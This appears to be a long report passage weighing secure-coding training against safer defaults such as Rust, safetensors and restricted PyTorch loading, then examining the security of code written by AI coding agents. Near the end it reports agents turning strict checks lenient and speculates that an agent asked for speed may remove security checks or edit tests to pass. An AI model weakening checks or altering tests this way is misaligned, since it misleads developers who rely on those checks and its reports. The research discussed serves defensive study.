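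Most of these studies can't show how quickly the skills fade, because the researchers tested people once or soon after the training. The same gap exists in teaching about encryption designed to resist quantum computers, a field where many developers will soon need retraining. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Education for Software Developers* (2026) reviews eight research papers and fifteen training offerings. None of the papers demonstrated that learners could apply their skills to unfamiliar programming tasks. One paper reported scores after four weeks, but it didn't describe the test conditions clearly enough to establish what people had retained. None of the training offerings reported evidence on either question.

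The closest measurements of how training fades come from novice programmers learning to debug, not from security training. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) retested four groups after three weeks. Novices who had received no instruction fell from 44% correct to 38% and took 31 minutes instead of 23. Those who had received concrete instruction tied to the code in front of them kept both their speed and their accuracy. This agrees with the common advice to train developers on their own kind of code. But the fall in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and the paper describes another group's improvement in speed as significant although its p-value is 0.359. At most, the experiment gives a reason to test that advice in security training.

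Detailed studies of individual companies point in a similar direction. Ryan and colleagues describe a study by Poller and others of a one-off security consultancy and training event. Momentum faded afterwards because the organisation's structure did nothing to maintain it. At another company, studied by Tuladhar and others, developers at first found it hard to apply formal training to their daily work. Improvements came from regular discussions about security and from learning on the job. These studies did not measure flaws, but they help to explain why a course might have little effect a year later.

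Fading matters a great deal for a company that trains its developers once a year. Suppose training at first reduces weaknesses by 31.5%, as in Kharma and colleagues' experiment, and the effect then halves every six months. The average reduction over the year is

31.5% × (1 − 0.25) ÷ (2 × ln 2) ≈ 17%.

If the effect halves every two months, the average is about 7.5%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so even an exact measurement the day after a course would leave its benefit over the year uncertain by a factor of two or more.

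### Evidence from shipped products

Microsoft's security programme is a well-known case of a company reducing its vulnerabilities. In early 2002, after a series of damaging attacks, Microsoft paused most work on Windows to train thousands of developers and review existing code. It later turned this effort into a permanent programme, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it mandatory for its main products. By Microsoft's count, Windows XP, released in 2001, had 119 disclosed vulnerabilities in its first year. Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole programme, had 66 in its first year, 45% fewer than XP.

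Training was only one part of the programme. Developers also had to work out how attackers might approach each feature, stop using certain dangerous functions, and run tools that searched the code for errors. Testers fed programs malformed input to make them fail, and security staff reviewed each product before release. Vista also had new built-in defences. Even if the programme caused the entire reduction of 53 vulnerabilities, the figures don't show how much of it was due to training.

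CISA's caution about vulnerability counts applies here too, because the counts depend on how many people are looking for flaws. A new version with few users may attract less attention from researchers. A rising count can also mislead. New entries in the US National Vulnerability Database rose from 6,487 in 2015 to 20,139 in 2021, according to Security Magazine. A company whose own count doubled over those years could have been improving relative to other companies, or fewer people could have been examining its products. Microsoft also chose which products and periods to compare, and it wanted to show that an expensive programme had worked.

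Denim Group's trainees reported a larger figure, 70% fewer security vulnerabilities in their applications after the course. But developers can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found, and people who have just taken a course tend to believe it helped. The firm's chief executive presented the figure at a security conference as a sign that good training reduces vulnerabilities, but an increase of two correct answers out of 15 is weak support for a claim that large.

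The survey by EMA, a research firm, has similar problems. According to Security Magazine, EMA surveyed 129 software development professionals, and over 60% of those whose organisations used continuous training said it had "greatly improved" code security. In the same group, 28.8% said they prevented more than 90% of vulnerabilities from reaching production. An organisation can't calculate the share it prevented without knowing how many vulnerabilities it missed. If it found 90 before release and customers later reported 5, it might claim to have prevented 95%, but if another 100 remained undiscovered, the true figure would be 46%.

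Selection bias is another problem. An organisation that pays for continuous training probably also has more money, stricter customers and managers who care about security. It may also use better tools. Ryan and colleagues cite research by Witschey and others that found a correlation between secure coding training and the adoption of security tools. So if trained developers write code with fewer flaws, the cause could be the tools, or whatever led the company to invest in both tools and training.

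EMA reports that 100% of organisations improved if they combined code reviews, scanning tools and continuous training from an outside provider. The article doesn't give the number of organisations that used this combination, and in a survey of 129 people it may have been a handful. It also doesn't name a sponsor, which matters because a result favouring outside providers would benefit a company that sells training.

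Companies that sell training also publish figures on how quickly their customers repair flaws. Veracode, which sells both code scanning and training, reported in 2022 that customers whose developers had completed at least one of its hands-on lessons fixed half of their flaws about two months sooner than other customers. Such data have an advantage over surveys because the scanner records when each flaw appears and disappears. But one lesson is unlikely to save two months by itself. Customers who sign up for lessons probably already take repairs seriously, and their managers may also set aside time to fix old flaws.

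Repair speed also doesn't measure how many flaws developers create, so a team could fix flaws faster and still introduce as many as before. The data also omit any flaw the scanner can't detect, such as a cache shared between customers if the scanner has no rule for it.

These commercial figures are probably more favourable than the full set of results would be, because a seller that finds no effect has little reason to publish. Any of them could still be true, since sellers have good access to data and customers might well benefit from their courses.

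### The trial that would settle it

Gasiba and colleagues write that a long-term study of how their games affect software quality "is not possible", because developers change jobs, programming languages change and attackers find new methods. These are good reasons to distrust a comparison of one team's code before and after training, but much weaker objections to a randomised trial. If researchers randomly choose which teams to train, these changes should affect trained and untrained teams about equally, so the difference between the groups still reflects the effect of the training.

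A useful trial would randomly assign whole teams to three groups, since colleagues share code and advice. The first group would receive the training. The second would receive a one-page checklist and an instruction to always follow it, which would show whether training adds anything to a reminder. The third would work as usual and receive the training after the trial. Dark Reading noted in 2013 that a new security standard for the payment card industry required developers to have training in secure coding, so employers covered by it couldn't leave a group untrained and could only compare one course with another.

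All the developers would then complete set tasks after a week, six months and a year. Some tasks would contain flaws taught in the course, while others would contain flaws it hadn't named, to test whether developers could apply the training more widely. For AI developers, the course might teach the danger of unpickling messages from a socket, and a later task might ask them to review a tensor loader that doesn't check positions. Outside reviewers would count the flaws without knowing which group had written the code. The researchers would publish their measures in advance, and nobody who sells training would control the results.

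Such a trial would need far more than 12 people. Suppose half of the untrained developers make a particular mistake and the researchers want to detect a fall to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.5 − 0.35)² ≈ 166 developers.

Colleagues tend to make similar mistakes, so each additional member of a team provides less new information. With teams of six and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, the required sample rises by half, to 250 developers per group. Three groups would need about 750 developers in 125 teams, which a few large technology companies could supply together.

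Measuring shipped vulnerabilities is harder because serious ones are rare. If an untrained team ships two a year and training cuts this to 1.4, a study would need about 74 teams in each group for a year to detect the difference, assuming that vulnerabilities occur independently. If an untrained team ships only one every five years, detecting the same percentage reduction would take about 740 teams per group. There are far fewer inference servers than that. Researchers studying AI infrastructure will therefore have to rely mainly on set tasks, and use shipped flaws from a wider range of software to check whether better results on those tasks lead to safer products.

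Employers would learn the most from comparing the trained developers with the checklist group a year later. If the trained developers found more of the unfamiliar flaws, the course would have taught them something a checklist can't. If the two groups did equally well, the employer could use the checklist and spend the rest of the training budget on something else.

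## Do safer defaults prevent more than training does?

Safer defaults have produced much stronger results than training, at least for flaws that a program can prevent by enforcing an exact rule. They also protect code written by developers who never took a course. The advantage is much smaller for flaws that depend on what a product is supposed to allow, such as sharing one customer's cached work with another.

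Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, makes the fullest case for defaults in *Safe Coding* (2025). He calls an operation risky if it is safe only under a condition that the programmer has to ensure. Reading entry *i* of an array in C is risky because *i* must be within the array's bounds. Running a database command is risky because the command must not contain text from an untrusted user. Whether the condition holds often depends on code elsewhere, perhaps in another team's module. vLLM's conversion of sparse tensors was risky because it was safe only if PyTorch had already checked the positions. Kern thinks it is unrealistic to expect developers to ensure such conditions every time, and says that education and bug hunting haven't reduced these flaws enough.

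Kern's remedy is to put each risky operation inside a module that is safe to call with any input. Sometimes the module can check that the operation is safe as the program runs. Rust's standard array type, for example, stores its own length and compares every index with it. Kern says the delay from such checks is often negligible, partly because the compiler can leave out those it can prove unnecessary.

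Other conditions can't be checked at that point, because text carries no record of where it came from. Google's safe database function therefore accepts only `TrustedSqlString`, a special type that developers can build only from text in the program's own source code. If a developer pastes a user's input into a command, the compiler reports an error, so the flawed program never runs.

An automatic check then blocks the risky operation everywhere else unless a team of experts approves an exception. The error message should direct developers to the safe alternative. Kern argues that this guides them better than one-off mandatory training because they get the advice when they need it and can't forget it. That would help developers who overlook a risk as well as those who don't know about it.

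Even a developer who knows to check for overflow can write a check that fails. In one of Kern's examples, a C function rejects negative inputs, adds two numbers and then tests whether the sum is negative, which would mean it was too large to store. The C standard lets the compiler assume that such an overflow never happens, so the widely used compiler gcc removes the test as redundant, and the program reads outside an array. Kern gives performance as one reason that language standards leave such cases undefined. A course could teach this rule of C, but in Rust the array's own check would still reject the index.

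### Results from Google

Hundreds of complex web applications at Google use frameworks designed on these principles. Kern reports that, over several years, they have together averaged fewer than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Bangert (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, calls cross-site scripting one of the most prevalent threats on the internet. The hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade.

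This evidence is observational, like most of the evidence on training. Nobody randomly assigned applications to use the frameworks, Kern works for the company that built them, and the number of reported flaws may differ from the number of actual flaws. Google's developers may also have had better reviewers and tools than developers elsewhere. But those advantages alone are unlikely to explain why hundreds of applications had almost none of a common flaw, and anyone can verify the mechanism by watching the compiler reject unsafe code.

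Around 2019, Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. These languages prevent most reads and writes outside the intended memory. According to Kern, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the 2025 share below 20%.

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), even though most of Android's existing code was still in C and C++. Their share therefore didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. If the counts and shares cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019, and more than that in 2024 unless the memory-safety count had dropped to about 22 or fewer. If researchers had lost interest in Android, or reviewers had become better at finding all kinds of flaws, the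 other flaws should have fallen as well. The difference suggests that memory-safe languages caused much of the drop.

The 2025 share is the latest available. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that total doesn't indicate whether the share is still falling.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers have found one potential memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is some 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers have had many more years to search the older code. Still, if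 they had found only a tenth of the flaws in the Rust code, its rate would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

Rust also seems to save developers time. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although teams may have chosen easier components for Rust. These figures don't measure how fast the programs run, but they would give even a manager who cares only about deadlines a reason to choose the safer language.

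None of this evidence compares defaults with training directly. The nearest comparison is between Google's figures and Kharma and colleagues' experiment, in which the 12 trained developers still left about nine weaknesses each. But that count covers many kinds of flaw, while Google's figures cover only the kinds its tools target.

### Model files that can run code

AI developers have applied the same approach to model files. Most people who run an open model download it from someone else, and many of these files use pickle.

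Unpickling a model carries the same danger as unpickling a message, because the file can name functions for Python to call. Libraries use this legitimately to turn stored bytes back into tensors, but an attacker can use it to run a command while the model loads, before the victim can test it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine.

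Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a JSON header followed by raw numbers. For a small array with 3 rows and 4 columns, the header might be:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [3, 4], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

This describes twelve numbers of 2 bytes each, in bytes 0 to 24 of the data. The format has no way to name a function, so the loader has nothing to run. The loader can also confirm that 3 × 4 × 2 equals 24 before it reads any weights. TensorFlow Lite lacked this kind of comparison between fields. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting memory.

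Trail of Bits, the security company behind *LeftoverLocals*, reviewed the safetensors code in March 2023. Two consultants spent a week on the review, according to the company's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). That is a short review, but the format is so simple that there is little to check. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, which ordered the review, then moved towards making safetensors their default, as EleutherAI explains in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

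Safetensors files also load faster than ordinary PyTorch files. According to the library's early documentation on Docs.rs, the format cut the time to load the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds, largely because each process could read only the tensors it needed. Loading onto a GPU was about twice as fast because the library skipped a copying step.

These are the developers' own measurements of an early version, and another format could also let each process read only part of a file. They don't prove that removing pickle made loading faster, but they make it hard to argue that fast loading requires pickle. Pickle's advantage is that it can store almost any Python object, which isn't necessary for a list of weights. Faster loading gives people who don't worry about security a reason to switch, and Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* lists it as the second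 reason to use the format.

The developers also left their own optimisation, faster GPU loading, off by default because outsiders hadn't examined it enough, but users could turn it on with a setting. This is close to the approach behind CISA's "loosening guide".

Even so, pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 collections of model files on Hugging Face, each with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file. The 21% that offered their model only as pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Collections with both pickle and safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion, though many of those users probably loaded the safetensors version.

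### PyTorch restricts what a file can do

Dropping pickle would have made millions of old PyTorch files unreadable, so PyTorch's developers instead added a restricted mode to `torch.load()` in November 2022 and made it the default about two years later, in version 2.6. The restricted mode calls only functions and classes on an approved list, according to *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the new default. Files of plain weights load as before, but files with other kinds of object fail until the user approves the unlisted functions and classes or sets `weights_only=False`, which restores full pickle.

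The second option is tempting because it always works. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular collections that had only pickle files contained a model that the restricted mode would reject. People had downloaded those 219 collections 79.6 million times in a month. Some library maintainers responded to users' complaints by turning the restriction off in their own code, which removes the protection for everyone who uses the library.

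Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce that temptation. It analyses the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a harmless file would need, and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests, some of them synthetic, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. It also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless models, so some users would still look for a way around it.

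In April 2025, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that Ji'an Zhou had found a way to run code even with the restricted mode on. This flaw, CVE-2025-32434, has a severity of 9.3 and affects every version before 2.6.0. Version 2.6.0 both fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default. Developers who had followed the security advice and turned on the restriction in an older version were still exposed.

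vLLM's developers were among them. They had originally loaded downloaded models with the restriction off, and after a report, CVE-2025-24357, they turned it on. According to GitLab's advisory database (2025), this didn't solve the problem for anyone running vLLM with an older PyTorch. Models in the safetensors format were never affected, as OSV notes in its entry for the original flaw.

Another flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt memory in restricted mode because the loader didn't properly check the file's instructions and its description of the stored data. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

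Restricted loading is likely to remain the weaker protection, because it still carries out instructions from the file and must block the harmful ones. It also checks the functions a file calls but not the numbers it contains, so vLLM's malicious sparse tensors got through. But Safetensors can't show whether somebody trained the model to misbehave, and it doesn't cover program code that comes with a model. PyTorch's `torch.hub` tool used to download and run such code from untrusted sources after only a warning. Since version 2.11, it has asked for confirmation first.

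### Who builds the default, and who gets it?

At Google, a small team of experts maintains the checks and safe libraries for thousands of developers, and the company can require every team to use them. No one has that authority over AI infrastructure, so each open-source project has to decide whether to build a protection and who will maintain it.

vLLM's contributors have built a small version of Kern's system. A script searches the project's code for lines that import pickle and reports an error unless the file is on an approved list. A comment above the list says that pickle has caused several of vLLM's vulnerabilities, suggests msgpack or Pydantic instead, and asks for a careful security review before anyone adds a file. In a copy for the related project vLLM-Omni, the list has three files, two of them tests.

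A check like this would probably have blocked the code in SGLang's image generation module, which called `pickle.loads()` directly. It might also have revealed the pickle inside LMCache's safe outer format. But it wouldn't have caught `recv_pyobj()`, the function behind ShadowMQ, which unpickles data inside the pyzmq library, so the calling code doesn't need to import pickle. The script would also miss `import json, pickle`, because it looks for "pickle" immediately after "import". The error message doesn't list the alternatives, so a developer has to open the script to find them.

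General-purpose tools offer something similar. Astral's *suspicious-pickle-import (S403)* describes a rule that flags pickle and three related modules. The rule is still in preview, and developers have to turn it on, which they are unlikely to do if they haven't thought about pickle.

Kern's approach is also harder to enforce in Python, the main language of vLLM and SGLang. The method relies on the language to stop other code from tampering with a safe module's internals, and Kern notes that languages like Python often protect those internals only through naming conventions. This is less of a problem because the method is meant to catch honest mistakes, and developers who bypass a module usually know they are doing it.

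A new default doesn't help anyone who never upgrades. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, each packaged in a different Debian release, as vulnerable to the January 2026 flaw. Version 1.13.1 also predates the restricted default. Similarly, a team that copies a file from vLLM doesn't get the script that checks it. PyTorch's restricted loading protects more programs because it is in a shared library, so it covers every program that upgrades and keeps the default.

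### Which method stops which flaw?

The table compares the four methods on flaws described earlier. Its entries are judgements based on those cases, because nobody has tested all four methods on the same code.

| Flaw | Training | Safer default | Automated scanning | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle on a socket | Helps if developers remember it | Blocks it if the project bans pickle | Finds direct uses | Can miss pickle inside a safe format |
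| Malicious model file | Teaches users to choose safe formats | Safetensors removes the code risk | Finds known attacks | Impractical for large files |
| Unchecked tensor positions | Helps if the course covers them | PyTorch could check every load | Needs a specific rule | Missed in vLLM |
| Checks only in debug builds | Easy to teach | Built-in bounds checks stop the bad access | Can list such checks | Easy to overlook |
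| Ray without a login | Rarely reaches the operator | Stops most strangers | Finds exposed machines | Happens before the operator's mistake |
| Cache shared between customers | Teaches developers to ask about it | Separates accounts, but not people within one | Unlikely to help | Good if reviewers ask whose data it is |

Scanning is most useful when the dangerous step has a recognisable name. It works less well on model files, because most scanners search for functions known to be harmful. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library. Kellas and colleagues got past two leading scanners with one model that used functions the scanners didn't list and another that called a forbidden function indirectly.

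Trail of Bits' own scanner instead accepts only functions on a list of those known to be safe. It is less likely to miss new attacks than a scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions, but it also rejects some harmless files, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

Reviewers can find flaws that no rule covers, but not reliably. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of reviewers initially noticed the missing range check. A language's built-in bounds check catches every out-of-range array index, but it wouldn't have caught the negative number in that experiment, because recognizing the error required understanding the holiday rules.

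The shared cache poses the same difficulty for Kern's method, which needs a condition that can be expressed and enforced in code. A developer could write a cache function that won't run without a customer's identity, but the function can't check whether it is the right identity, for example when a reseller's customers share one account. Only someone who knows the business can decide which customers should share a cache. Separate caches by default would still protect operators who have never considered the question, with the loss of capacity described earlier.

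Safe modules also need skilled people to write them. Rust lets developers perform risky operations inside blocks labelled `unsafe`, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Android's one Rust flaw was in such a block, in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and could write past the end of the block's memory. The developers caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have prevented an attack, because it leaves guarded gaps around large allocations, and a write into a gap crashes the program.

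Android's team responded partly by adding a module on unsafe code to its Rust course. Most developers at a company with good defaults rarely need that knowledge, but those who write the risky 4% need a lot of it. In AI software, the equivalent group would include the people who maintain PyTorch's loader and vLLM's messaging code, whose mistakes affect everyone who builds on their work.

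## Who needs the training when AI writes the code?

Secure coding courses assume that the people taking them will write code, which is becoming less true at companies that build AI models. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The source is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, so it benefits from reporting high figures, but it can be held liable for false statements in such a filing.

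According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), Google reports that coding agents generate 75% of its new code. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run programs. This figure is not specifically about inference servers.

The increase in volume makes review much harder. Suppose an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 and now produces 4,500. A colleague who can carefully read 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to review one day's work.

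### How secure is the code?

Veracode, which sells code scanning and training, regularly gives models the same kind of programming tasks and checks the results for known vulnerabilities. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the average pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first report. The eleven newest models average at most about 60%, since six scored only 50 to 53% and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Their scores are worth separating out because the overall average may include every model since the programme began, in which case it would change slowly even if new models were much better.

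The results varied greatly by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tasks but cross-site scripting in only 15%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on harder tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, with the agent writing a function, whole files or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

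Depending on the agent, 74 to 91% of the programs worked. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of the tasks. The researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible and favoured difficult cases, so this result doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Human developers had presumably written most of the original vulnerable code, and the researchers didn't ask other developers to do the same tasks, so the result also doesn't show that AI is worse than people.

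The differences between types of weakness are more useful for AI developers. The last column below gives the closest match among the flaws described earlier, though these matches are a matter of judgement.

| Weakness | Worked and was secure | Similar flaw in AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Tensor positions outside the declared shape |
| Deserialization | 19.0% | Pickle on a socket |
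| Access control | 18.3% | Ray without a login |
| Server fetches an address the attacker chose | 2.4% | Picture links that reach internal machines |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Cache shared between customers |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include a bounds check because it is part of writing a function well, but that agents can't tell from the code which data a customer is allowed to see.

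One of the deserialization tasks involved a flaw much like the pickle ones. An agent using Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to write a Java class that read uploaded YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, ran 33 of its own checks and fixed a bug it found. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the YAML library's default loader, which let an uploaded file specify which classes to create. Two other models used the library's safe loader. A developer who knew about pickle but not about YAML could easily have approved the Kimi version.

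### Agents copy the flaws around them

In established projects, the existing code strongly affects what an agent writes. Sun and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in five widely used C and C++ projects. In each pair, the agent filled in the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

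All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one pair, it read a neighbouring file both times and included a bounds check only when that file had one. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also copied flaws.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications that didn't depend on the existing ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of working, secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications with unrelated flaws made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular mistakes rather than become careless in general.

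SGLang's developers inherited ShadowMQ by copying a file from vLLM, but an agent can spread a flaw just by imitating the surrounding code when it writes something new. Repairing a flaw therefore also protects future code, provided the developers repair similar code elsewhere in the project. An agent working on SGLang, for example, might imitate any of the project's many calls to `pickle.loads()`.

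These projects were real, but the researchers chose the tasks and looked for places with similar code nearby. So the results show that agents copy flaws, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

### Flaws in released software

Georgia Tech's Systems Software and Security Lab looks for published vulnerabilities (CVEs) that AI-written code introduced. It found six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The lab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, of which 43 were critical or high severity.

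The lab found those 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, but that ratio doesn't reliably measure AI's share. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the remaining cases had no detectable sign of AI. OpenClaw, an apparently AI-written project, has more than 300 security advisories, yet the lab could confidently link only about 20 to AI. Zhao estimates that the total is 5 to 10 times the number detected. The monthly increase could come from more AI-written code, better detection or more people looking for flaws.

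There is a direct comparison with human developers for one kind of mistake, exposing passwords and keys. In public code, changes made with Claude Code exposed them more than twice as often as changes made by people alone, according to a 2026 GitGuardian report that IBM cites. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks. The difference may partly reflect who uses Claude Code, because beginners are probably more likely both to rely on an agent and to leave a password in the code.

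### Does an agent told to make code faster remove checks?

No published study seems to have tested whether code becomes less secure when AI agents are asked to make it faster. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, in which experts examined 20 failed attempts per model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and occasionally "optimized" a strict check into a lenient one. But nobody had asked it for speed, and the researchers don't say how many times this happened.

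An AI agent asked to reduce latency may well remove a security check. It will probably measure which lines take the most time, and checking every position in a large sparse tensor could take several milliseconds, enough to stand out. If the speed test contains only harmless tensors, removing the check makes the program faster without causing any errors in the test.

On the other hand, agents are relatively good at bounds checks, and Sun and colleagues found that they often copied checks already present in a project. That might make them less likely to delete one. But these results are about adding checks to new code, so they don't settle whether an agent would keep an existing check that prevents it from reaching a speed target.

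A simple experiment could test whether asking AI agents for faster code leads them to remove security checks. Researchers could give agents a working loader with several necessary checks and ask one group to make it faster, another to make it faster without weakening any protection, and a third to make it easier to read. Hidden tests would count the missing checks. The third group would show how many checks disappear in a rewrite that isn't meant to improve speed.

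Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can write tests for the protections before asking for speed:

```python
def test_rejects_row_outside_shape():
    bad = make_sparse(rows=[5], cols=[2],
                      values=[7.0], shape=(3, 4))
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        load_embedding(bad)
```

This is the false position from the earlier sparse tensor example. If the agent removes the check, this test fails. The agent shouldn't have permission to change the test, since it could then make the test pass without restoring the check.

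Such tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. This test would have caught vLLM's original sparse tensor flaw but not the later one, which appeared only when two loads overlapped. An agent could also keep the check but make it unsafe when several requests arrive together.

### What a security instruction changes

Wu and colleagues reran their tasks with one additional sentence, asking the agent to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose sharply for three of the four models:

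| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of programs that worked changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the reminder did little harm. The reminder resembles the instruction to store passwords securely in the experiments on human developers. In both cases, some of the knowledge went unused until somebody asked for it.

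However, a reminder to write secure code doesn't provide a missing policy. With the reminder, the three models that improved got about half of the deserialization and memory safety tasks right, but they still almost never prevented information exposure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also found that asking for secure code only sometimes helps. In some cases, the model wrote insecure code and added a comment warning that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application".

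When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing structure and style, the agents copied more from neighbouring code, both good and bad. For GLM-5.3, the harm from insecure web applications doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs from existing code removed the harm for Claude Opus 5 and reduced it for GLM-5.3, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given this warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style.

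Many coding agents can read a file of standing instructions at the start of each task, so a team doesn't have to repeat them. For an inference server, the file might include:

- Never unpickle data from a network, including through `recv_pyobj()`.
- Listen on localhost unless the operator sets another address.
- Reject tensor positions outside the declared shape, in release builds too.
- Don't reuse cached work between accounts.
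- If a faster version removes or relaxes a check, stop and ask.

These rules are untested, and results from a general reminder may not predict how well they would work. Someone also has to know about the flaws to write the rules. The file applies that person's knowledge, including any mistakes, to every task. For an exact rule, such as the ban on pickle, an automatic check in the project is safer because the agent can't overlook it.

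### Can another model check the work?

An agent can often find a flaw in code it has just written. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain the code, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed a similar passage elsewhere. These explanations may not describe how the model produced the code, but they are consistent with the difference between the secure and insecure projects.

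If 50 of 100 changes were vulnerable and the review caught 70% of those 50, 15 vulnerable changes would remain even if every repair worked. The researchers had the agents review only vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise on safe code. Each false alarm takes someone's time or leads the agent to change correct code.

Before accepting a change, FALCON, the system in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), attacks the new code. If the attack works, FALCON gives the coding agent the failing example so it can repair the code. It repeats this up to five times. In tests on 186 Python tasks, it improved security with every reported combination of tools and models, and the programs mostly kept working. The same model wrote and attacked the code, so a team may benefit from a separate review without paying for a second model.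 The team would still pay for the extra work, which in the worst case means five attacks and up to five repairs for one change.

A different model may still catch different flaws. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six models produced a secure, working program in 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone. But to get the full benefit, a team would have to identify which of the six programs was secure, which the researchers did with hidden tests. Letting an agent work longer didn't seem to help. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and did best, while three other models took about twice as many and did worse.

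AI can also search for old flaws. OpenSSF's October 2026 guide, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*, recommends looking for possible flaws in one step and confirming them in a separate one, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws. It also recommends repeating the search until new runs find nothing useful, since each run may miss something different.

The guide advises much more caution about repairs. AI often fixes the symptom and leaves the cause, breaks a nearby feature or introduces a new flaw, so OpenSSF recommends automated tests and human review before anyone accepts a patch. *SecProbe* (2026) supports that caution. No combination of model and tools fully succeeded more than 30% of the time across 353 tasks that required agents to find and repair vulnerabilities. Many repairs were partly right, and the agent with the best average raised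 the vulnerable projects' average score from 44.5 to about 76.

Finding flaws faster also creates work for maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, as OpenSSF notes, but Mozilla has a large security team. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer two reports about serious flaws that year, so sending them hundreds more might not make the software safer.

### The case for training people less

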